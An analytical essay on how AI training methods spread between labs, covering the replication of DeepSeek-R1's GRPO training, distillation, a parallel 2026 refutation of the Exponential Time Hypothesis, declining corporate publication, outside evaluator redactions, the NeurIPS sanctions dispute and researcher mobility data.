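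DeepSeek did not release R1's training code or full training data. In late January 2025, days after the model's release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, started a public project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts.

### What others had to work out

The GRPO formula fits on one line, and DeepSeek's January paper explained how to choose the reward, but teams that tried to repeat the result still ran into trouble. Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-weight model with plain GRPO, and it scored 30% on the AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. That gap is a rough measure of what the January paper left out. After changing several parts of the method, the team reached 50% and published its version, called DAPO, in March 2025, less than two months after the January paper.

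*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes DAPO's main changes. The first is to discard any group in which the answers are all right or all wrong. The rewards in such a group are equal, so their standard deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens more often as the model improves. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 answers will contain no wrong answer.

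DAPO also changes how the loss is averaged, which affects long answers. A common form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000, so training does less to discourage rambling. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group together, which gives each token the same weight.

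DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect, however useful it was. *AgentMath* (2025) adopts the higher limit to help the model learn from unlikely tokens that matter for complex reasoning. DeepSeek had loosened the same constraint with its own setting of 10, but did not publish that number until the autumn, six months after DAPO's fix. The DAPO team seems to have found the problem independently and fixed it in a different way.

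Later work kept the core of GRPO but changed other parts in different ways. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which DeepSeek had kept low, and *Reasoning Curriculum* also drops the reward for formatting. *AgentMath* goes back to averaging within each answer. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites at least five variants of GRPO, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026) still started from the basic algorithm and a rule-based check of the answer. The method also spread beyond mathematics. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes SWE-RL, which trained a model to repair software by comparing its fixes with the ones programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in a standard test.

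Many groups did not need to repeat R1's training, because they could distil R1 by training another model on its outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam. Epoch AI gives scores of 72.6% for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba that was distilled this way and 55.5% for a 7-billion-weight one. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough. By the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token, training the larger model on that many tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. This leaves out the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the Qwen model. But a group that wanted a capable reasoning model in early 2025 could get one without understanding reinforcement learning.

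DeepSeek's R1 has abilities similar to o1's, but DeepSeek may have trained it with a quite different algorithm, so none of this reveals how OpenAI trained o1. R1 is good evidence that secrecy failed to keep the ability from others for long, but weak evidence about whether others learned OpenAI's method. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs, so the abilities of DeepSeek's models may come partly from American models.

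### AlphaFold 2

The same pattern appeared in biology a few years earlier. AlphaFold 2, a system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind demonstrated it at a blind prediction contest in November 2020 and published the full method in July 2021.

According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. The timing fits RoseTTAFold, a system from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose paper appeared the same month as DeepMind's. The academics had seen the contest results and an outline of the design, so they knew more about their target than DeepSeek knew about o1's training method. Their system was less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

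Both groups had public material to train on and an objective way to measure progress. Biologists had spent decades depositing protein structures in a shared database, and DeepSeek could use mathematics problems with known answers. A team with both can try an idea, look at the score and try another. A method for improving a model's judgement on questions where experts disagree, for example, would be much harder to rebuild, because the team couldn't easily tell when it had succeeded.

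### A theorem that two labs proved in the same month

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science. This is a mathematical result, not a training method, but the dates are unusually precise.

The conjecture concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each of which involves three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies all of them. With n variables, checking every assignment takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that some constant c above zero exists such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn with an expression that grows more slowly than n:

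n × log log n / √(log n)

For large enough n, this falls below cn for any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October in its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), followed within about a day. According to the paper, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

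Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. This is plausible, but it is the company's own claim, made after OpenAI's announcement. In its statement, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone there had heard rumours about OpenAI's work before 16 October. OpenAI's model must have found the result before the announcement on 26 October, and possibly before Claude did, because OpenAI first had to prepare a paper and a computer-checked proof and consult outside experts. The ten days between Claude's discovery and OpenAI's announcement therefore don't measure the gap between the discoveries.

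If Anthropic's account is right, neither company could have kept the result to itself for long, however good its security. Both models had presumably learned from the same published mathematics. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, some only a year or two old, so the necessary mathematics may have become available only recently. Both algorithms also count the solutions instead of just detecting one, so they may rest on related ideas. If AI systems with similar training do a growing share of AI research, labs may more often find the same training methods at nearly the same time, though this is speculation from one example in a different field.

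Outsiders who read the proofs also moved quickly. By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version that gave up some of the algorithm's speed. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them acknowledging that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas were their own. These authors knew the hypothesis was false and had at least one complete argument to study. Readers can check a proof from its text alone, but they can't check a training run from the paper describing it.

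### What it is worth to know that something works

The cases differ most in what the followers had when they started.

| Case | What the followers had | Time to result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 after o1 | Test results and a brief description of the training | 4 months |
| RoseTTAFold after AlphaFold 2 | Contest results and an outline of the design | About 7 months |
| DAPO after DeepSeek-R1 | Model weights and a recipe without most settings | Under 2 months |
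| Simpler refutations of the hypothesis | A complete proof | About 2 days |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on the hypothesis | Nothing from each other, by Anthropic's account | Unknown, probably days or weeks |

The DAPO team and the researchers who simplified the proofs quickly copied and adapted a recipe. DeepSeek and the protein researchers knew that a result was possible but had little or no recipe, and they took longer. Anthropic, if its discovery was independent, needed neither a recipe nor the knowledge that the result was possible. The delays are only loosely comparable, because training a model takes longer than writing out a proof.

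Epoch AI refers to "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough persuades others to try to reproduce it. A breakthrough could also shorten their search. As an invented example, suppose a lab has ten equally promising research directions, each takes a month to test, and only one works. Finding it by testing them in random order would take 5.5 months on average. If a rival's product lets the lab rule out all but two, the average falls to 1.5 months. A demonstration also changes how a lab should interpret a failed experiment. Before o1, a team whose reinforcement learning run went badly could reasonably have concluded that the approach didn't work, but afterwards it had good reason to look for a mistake in its own setup.

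The running story behind the phrase also shows why this effect is hard to measure. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. But Landy had been trying for years and had already run about 4:02 several times, so he might have broken four minutes that summer anyway. DeepSeek was in a similar position, having published GRPO seven months before o1 and built a strong base model by the end of 2024. Nobody outside the company can tell whether o1 saved it a year or a few weeks. Epoch AI reports that several other labs also produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. This makes it more likely that the announcement helped, but it could also mean that the whole field was already close to producing such models.

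A nonproliferation rule that protected only the training method would still let other labs learn that the method works. OpenAI could sell access to o1 without revealing how it had trained the model, but doing so showed everyone that the training had worked. To withhold that information as well, a government would have to restrict the release of the product, or at least its test results.

### The cases nobody hears about

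All of these attempts succeeded, which is partly why they are known. A lab that tries to rebuild a competitor's method and fails has little reason to publish, and there is no list of the teams that tried to match o1 in late 2024 and gave up.

Training methods that stay secret are even harder to count, because outsiders may not know they exist. Suppose a lab has 100 private methods and its rivals rebuild 20 of them. A historian working from public sources would find those 20 and might conclude that methods always spread, even though the other 80 had not. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI is indirect evidence that some methods have stayed secret.

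The sample is also skewed toward famous results. AlphaFold 2, o1 and the Exponential Time Hypothesis all attracted many talented people as soon as the news came out. A trick that makes training 5% cheaper attracts nobody and may leave no visible trace in the finished model. It might stay private for years, or half a dozen labs might find it in the same month without ever learning that the others had it.

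Parallel discoveries have the same problem. OpenAI announced two other results alongside its refutation, one in harmonic analysis and one in quantum field theory. To learn how often labs make the same discovery, someone would have to check how many of one company's results the other had also reached, including results that neither published.

A fair sample of training methods would start with everything a lab knew on some past date and record when each item first appeared elsewhere. Only the labs could draw up such a list. Publishing one from 2022 would probably do a company very little harm, though a current one would reveal whatever was still secret.

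## What companies publish and what conferences carry

The papers and technical reports of the past decade show what labs were willing to disclose at the time, though no lab has published a list of its old secrets. *Attention Is All You Need*, Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, contains enough detail for a competent team to rebuild the model. It describes every layer of the network, the learning-rate schedule, the public translation data and the hardware. The largest model was trained on eight graphics chips for three and a half days.

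OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 was nearly as open. It gives the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight model sizes, and breaks down the training text, 60% of which came from a filtered crawl of the web. OpenAI didn't release the weights or identify two collections of books in the training text.

This openness had ended by March 2023, when OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4. The report covers test results and safety at length but omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Google's PaLM paper of April 2022 described a model with 540 billion weights in detail, but its PaLM 2 report of May 2023 omitted the model's size and architecture.

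| Model | Size and architecture | Training settings | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (2017) | Full | Full | Named public datasets |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Nearly full | Most | Sources and proportions, two unidentified |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Only that it is a transformer | None | General description |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Full | Most | Amount and general description |

For a decade, technology companies had attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that the release of ChatGPT prompted leading firms to ask employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

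### A forecast from 2022

In 2022 a researcher compared what developers had disclosed about nine language models, most of them similar to GPT-3. The developers had almost always published the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a team chooses before training, but they had disclosed much less of everything else. Five of the nine models came without training code, and only EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released its full training dataset. Until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, nobody outside the organisations that built models like GPT-3 could download their weights.

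The researcher also estimated what each disclosure was worth to a follower. Knowing the hyperparameters of a model like GPT-3 saved about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it (90% confidence interval 1% to 20%), or roughly $440,000 for GPT-3. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings for its own 20-billion-weight model because it couldn't afford to search for better ones, and this probably saved it about two weeks.

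One person guesses that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI would have saved about two months and Meta only about two weeks. The interval for EleutherAI runs from one month to six. Still, the difference is plausible, since Meta already employed engineers who could write such code, while EleutherAI relied mostly on people working part-time. If the difference is real, a rule against releasing code would slow small groups more than it would slow a frontier lab's competitors.

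The researcher was 70% confident that, in each following year, the top three developers (at the time Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would publish less on average than they did in 2022. Within months, the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 reports supported the forecast. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a later study that found the industry was withholding key information. The trend is clearly toward less openness, but scoring the forecast for every year would be difficult because it didn't specify how to measure openness.

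The researcher also gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and deliberately spread its capabilities. Meta was the suggested candidate. The forecast has held so far, although DeepSeek and Alibaba have since become more important examples than Meta.

### Six months at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report, in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead. The newspaper also reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

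The earlier formula for the value of an insight in time also applies to a six-month embargo. If everyone else's methods improve threefold a year without the insight, they make up a 1.7-fold saving in compute during the embargo, or a 2.4-fold saving if they improve sixfold a year. Most of the individual refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. An ordinary insight could therefore lose most or all of its advantage before anyone else reads about it. An insight that cut compute tenfold would still be worth 9 to 19 months to a reader when the paper came out.

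An embargo would also barely show in publication statistics. The number of papers would dip for six months and then recover, even though every later paper would still come out six months late. Vetting is harder to assess, because outsiders don't see the papers that a company blocks.

Other American labs have recently disclosed mostly results. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published show competitors how fast the two companies are improving, but not which training changes produced the improvement.

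### How much Chinese developers reveal

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, is much closer in detail to the GPT-3 paper than to the GPT-4 report. It gives the number of weights, the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text and the 2.8 million chip-hours used. It also explains how DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at low precision to save time and memory. Readers can use the published figures to check Epoch AI's estimate of V3's training compute, which they can't do for GPT-4.5. At six operations per active weight per token, 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

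Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a report on its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. The report describes a change to the training algorithm that kept a trillion-weight model stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. Instability in large runs is expensive to investigate, and a lab trying to catch up would otherwise have to learn how to prevent it from its own failed runs.

Some of this openness comes automatically with downloadable weights. Users can't run the file without code that specifies how the layers fit together, so the developer has to disclose the architecture. Disclosing the training method is optional, and Chinese developers also withhold parts of it, as DeepSeek at first did with most of R1's settings. Chinese reports are often about as vague as American ones about training data.

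Nationality alone doesn't explain the difference, since Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 was as detailed as DeepSeek's. Both companies were giving away weights instead of relying mainly on selling access to them. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had changed industry practices, which suggests that Western labs read these reports too.

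### Why companies publish at all

A company that publishes a method loses some of its advantage, so it needs a reason to publish. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons from research on corporate science. Publishing shows potential recruits and investors that a company has skilled people, and it advertises the company's technical ability to customers. It can also prevent a competitor from patenting the same idea.

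Credit is important to researchers. They often want colleagues to be able to check and build on their work, and a job that forbids this is less attractive. But companies can offer other benefits instead, such as the salaries, computing resources and proprietary data that Besiroglu and colleagues mention. As pay for leading researchers has soared, the right to publish has probably become less important in attracting them.

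Companies also publish to set standards. If outside programmers adopt a company's tools, they find bugs, contribute improvements and already know the tools when the company hires them. Google released its language model BERT in 2018. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of papers studying BERT models at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, more than tripled, reaching about 3% of the conference's papers. Nvidia released the code for its Megatron language model but withheld the weights. This made commercial sense because people who used the code to train their own models would need chips, which Nvidia sells.

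A paper that demonstrates an impressive result will attract recruits even if it omits the settings needed to repeat it. A company that sells access to its model gains little by explaining how to train a competing one, but a chip maker may gain a lot. Google's experience with the transformer is now a warning against publishing methods. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, notes that Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid it for them.

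### What a count of papers leaves out

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, led the largest attempt to count what private AI companies publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes the study, which his team posted as a preprint in July 2026. The team looked at all 317 AI companies that were private and valued above $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, a sign that the company had contributed substantially.

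They found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. In 2025 the companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers. The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

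Ioannidis wanted to know whether outsiders could check these companies' scientific claims. His figures are less useful for measuring how methods spread. The sample excludes listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google, which published the transformer. It also counts only papers with a company employee as first or corresponding author.

The study's largest omission is blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face points out that peer review takes months or years, so many AI companies announce a model in a post and release the code or data alongside it. A company could have no papers in the study and still have released a model that thousands of people had downloaded and analyzed. Ghosh's main criterion is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it.

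Besiroglu and colleagues took a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, picked out the 94 that presented a new machine learning model, and checked whether the authors had released the code. They estimate that about 81% of purely academic teams did so, compared with about 49% of purely industrial ones. (They describe industry teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms.) With so few papers, the standard error is large, and the industrial rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The data also end in 2021, before the large labs became much more secretive.

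Even a perfect count of papers and code would weight them all equally, though some matter far more than others. The transformer and Chinchilla papers account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A lab could keep its one important method secret and still have a high count by publishing a hundred papers a year on minor topics. A short paper can also go unnoticed until someone finds a use for it, as happened with DeepSeek's GRPO.

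A better test would be to have a competent outside team try to rebuild a model from what its developer has published, and see how close they get. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team effectively did this with R1's method, and their first attempt fell well short. Such tests are expensive, and for a model like GPT-4 the team would have almost no published information to start from.

### What outside evaluators may print

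By 2026 the arguments over disclosure had extended to outside evaluators invited in by the labs. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

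The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require information that the lab considers crucial intellectual property.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, though it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not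 to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

A week later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators were to work there and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still keep details private, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

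For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's own findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow further progress but kept the main conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists what the evaluators had seen: measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area of training, scores for internal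 models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

Few items on that list are training recipes, but a competitor could skip experiments if it learned how Anthropic divided its compute between types of training, or which obstacles had turned out not to matter. So Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, is credible. But it also suits Anthropic, because companies have other motives for keeping such figures private, and outsiders can't check how much the figures would help a competitor.

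An earlier document shows that withholding figures can also obscure risk. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

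The public statement was accurate, but it did not show how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A nonproliferation regime that relied on inspectors would face the same difficulty, because evidence of how fast a lab is progressing may also help others catch up.

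### The NeurIPS sanctions episode

Conferences are the other main public route for research. Tens of thousands of people attend NeurIPS each year to present papers, criticise one another's work and recruit. Google presented the transformer there in 2017. A foundation in San Diego runs the conference, so it is subject to American sanctions law, which led to a dispute in 2026 over who could take part.

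On 23 March the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook with a link to a US government database of entities under sanctions. The handbook implied that NeurIPS would not review or publish papers from anyone listed there, including Huawei, the chip maker SMIC and the AI company Megvii. That Friday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, announced a boycott. Reuters reported that CAST would stop accepting applications to fund attendance and would no longer count NeurIPS papers as research outputs in its funding programmes. The China Computer Federation also called for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help run the review process.

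The organisers reversed the rule four days after it appeared. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. The linked database covered far more than the restrictions the conference had to follow. According to The Wire China, the organisers had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

CAST did not reverse its own decision to stop counting NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work, though it said it would acknowledge a paper's academic impact if a Chinese academic society evaluated it. NeurIPS papers still became less valuable to researchers who need CAST's support.

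A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair at the conference told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look politically incorrect and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because co-authors in different countries and companies had different constraints. Both spoke anonymously before the May deadline, so their accounts explain the pressure not to submit but aren't evidence of how many people stayed away.

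The conference itself offers little evidence so far of the boycott's effect. It opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. Demand was evidently strong, since Sydney and Atlanta had waiting lists before NeurIPS reopened registration to the public for the remaining places. But the conference website gives no totals for submissions or attendance, or a breakdown by country. The most useful figure would be the share of accepted papers from Chinese institutions. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis by the tracking tool AI World. A sharp fall in China's share from 2025 would suggest that the boycott had worked.

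If Chinese researchers stopped submitting to NeurIPS and attending it, that might not reduce the number of Chinese methods that reach the outside world. Researchers can post a preprint or submit to another conference, and anyone can read accepted NeurIPS papers online. But those who stayed away would miss the reviewers' criticism, the job offers and the conversations in which people mention what failed.

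Joint work is a better indicator of that kind of contact, and it was declining well before March. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019. Since then, research networks have increasingly clustered around one country or the other. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, said that researchers now worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university.

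## Career data on researchers who change labs or countries

A lab that hires a competitor's researcher benefits from that person's experience for as long as they stay. Economists and data companies count such moves using public career records, mostly LinkedIn profiles and the affiliations printed on papers. These records show where a person worked and when, but not what they knew or told new colleagues.

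### What a new employee can lawfully bring

Trade secret law doesn't cover an engineer's general skill, so someone who has spent three years keeping large training runs stable can do the same for a new employer.

Researchers also remember what failed. In the earlier example of a lab with ten research directions, a recruit who had seen eight of them fail would save the lab an average of four months of searching. A company may be able to claim the detailed results of failed experiments as trade secrets, but it has little to object to if a former employee never proposes a particular experiment at the new lab.

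Judgement is even harder to separate from the researcher. An experienced researcher might suspect that a failed idea is worth retrying at a larger scale, or that a good result on a small model will disappear on a large one. They can act on that suspicion without disclosing anything confidential, and they may not remember which experiments it came from.

### Moves between frontier labs

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% joined one of three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

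DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio for 2025 was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. These ratios depend on how fast a lab is hiring as well as how many people leave, so they don't measure how much knowledge each lab loses. If two labs each start with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them to the rest of the industry in a year, but one hires 200 people and the other hires 1,600, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 16 to 1. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so growth probably explains much of the difference between their ratios.

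DeepMind probably gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems overall, although Zeki also describes it as having a net loss in these fields. Zeki bases this on shares, since 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But two people joined for every one who left, so about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left, although a newcomer doesn't immediately replace someone who helped train Gemini.

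Retention rates are more useful for judging how methods might spread. According to data from the venture capital firm SignalFire (Fortune, 2025), Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

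Together, the two datasets allow a rough estimate of how soon somebody who knows a method will be working for a competitor. Suppose each person who knows it has a 22% chance of leaving within two years, like DeepMind's recent hires, and 60% of leavers join one of the three competitors above. Each person then has about a 13% chance of joining one of them. If n people know the method and make their decisions independently, the chance that at least one joins a competitor is:

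1 − (1 − 0.132)^n

The chance that at least one person leaves is 51% if five people know the method and 94% if twenty do. The inputs to this estimate come from different years, and recent hires may leave more readily than veterans. People also tend to leave in groups, which lowers the chance that anyone leaves in a given year but means that more knowledge goes with them when they do. Even so, a lab where twenty people use a method daily should expect one of them to be at a competitor within a couple of years.

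Restricting publication may also spread methods another way, by leading more researchers to change labs. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's staffing trouble coincided with its tighter rules on publishing, which may have made the lab less attractive to researchers. The timing alone is weak evidence, and current and former employees gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

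Older data show that recruitment of AI workers was becoming more concentrated even before ChatGPT. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* draws on about 535 million employment records from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of firms received 55.8% of AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In the American network for 2022, the best-connected of 2,255 firms had exchanged AI workers with 711 others. A firm with that many connections can both pick up and pass on a lot of experience.

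The leading group was also less stable for AI jobs, with 27% of the most central American firms dropping out of the top tenth in a typical year, compared with about 10% for non-AI jobs. However, the researchers identified AI jobs by keywords, which don't distinguish people who train frontier models from people who apply ordinary machine learning at a bank. They also counted only moves between firms headquartered in the same region, so their network contains no moves between the United States and China.

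### Whether the methods moved too

In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and co-led Google's Gemini project, left for OpenAI. The same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one important hire can lead to others, and two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

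Anthropic didn't need to hire anyone to learn how AlphaFold 2 worked, because DeepMind had published the method five years earlier. Its hire may have brought judgement about which scientific problems would suit similar methods. By contrast, Google has not published everything about how it trains Gemini, and Shazeer, as a co-leader of the project, presumably knows much of the rest. But OpenAI keeps its methods secret too, so outsiders can't check whether its training changed after he arrived.

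Some researchers have returned to labs they had left. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Barret Zoph had also returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, then left again. Meta spent heavily on leading researchers, but several soon left, some for OpenAI. In a career dataset, those recruits' arrivals and departures cancel out, but Meta keeps whatever they taught their colleagues.

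Even a detailed profile may not show whether someone works on training methods. "Member of technical staff", a common title at AI labs, can cover both a person who designs training algorithms and a person who maintains servers. The lab can also be hard to identify. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) leaves Meta's AI group out of its comparison of frontier labs because LinkedIn doesn't list the group separately from the rest of Meta.

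Even complete career records can't show whether a researcher brought a training method to a new lab. If a researcher joins in March and the lab's next model is better in September, the improvement could have come from the recruit, a public paper, an existing employee's idea or more chips. Proving that the recruit brought the method would require evidence that the old lab had used it, that the new lab hadn't, and that the recruit introduced it. That takes internal records from both companies, which rarely become public unless one sues the other.

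### How far ahead insiders are

Another approach is to ask how much more insiders know than everyone else. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that for someone trying to make AI go well, access to one frontier lab's private information would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees he had asked gave similar answers, though he hadn't surveyed them systematically.

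The outsider in this comparison, Shlegeris, often talks to people at the labs and sometimes hears what sound like leaks of proprietary information, so a researcher without those contacts would be further behind. Insiders don't know everything either, because labs restrict some projects to the people working on them, and an employee of one lab has to learn about the others through rumours and announcements.

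Shlegeris thinks inside knowledge of safety work matters most, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do, and then algorithms and architecture. He ranks those last partly because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. This suggests that closed labs don't have many important secret methods. He acknowledges that distillation weakens the argument, because it can hide how far behind a developer's own methods are.

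His other reason is that most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on the details of the training algorithm. That is a good reason for a safety researcher to worry less about missing those details, but it doesn't affect their value to a competitor. A trick that halves the cost of training might save a competitor a lot of money even if it teaches a safety researcher nothing. The 2.5 months therefore shouldn't be read as how long a secret training method stays valuable.

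One of Shlegeris's examples of an algorithmic secret that mattered is the Chinchilla result, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it in 2022. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, so the knowledge could have moved with them. But both companies were studying how models improve with scale, and each could have found the result in its own experiments.

The other example suggests that researchers who leave don't always take a secret with them. OpenAI had an early form of its reasoning work, known as Q*, by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the approach. If so, one of the most valuable insights of the period stayed largely inside OpenAI for most of a year, while the company was losing a substantial share of its recent hires. Those who left may not have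 worked on the project, or they may have kept their promises. Shlegeris's account is hearsay, but it is a useful check on the calculation above, which gives the chance that someone who knows a method joins a competitor, not the chance that they pass it on.

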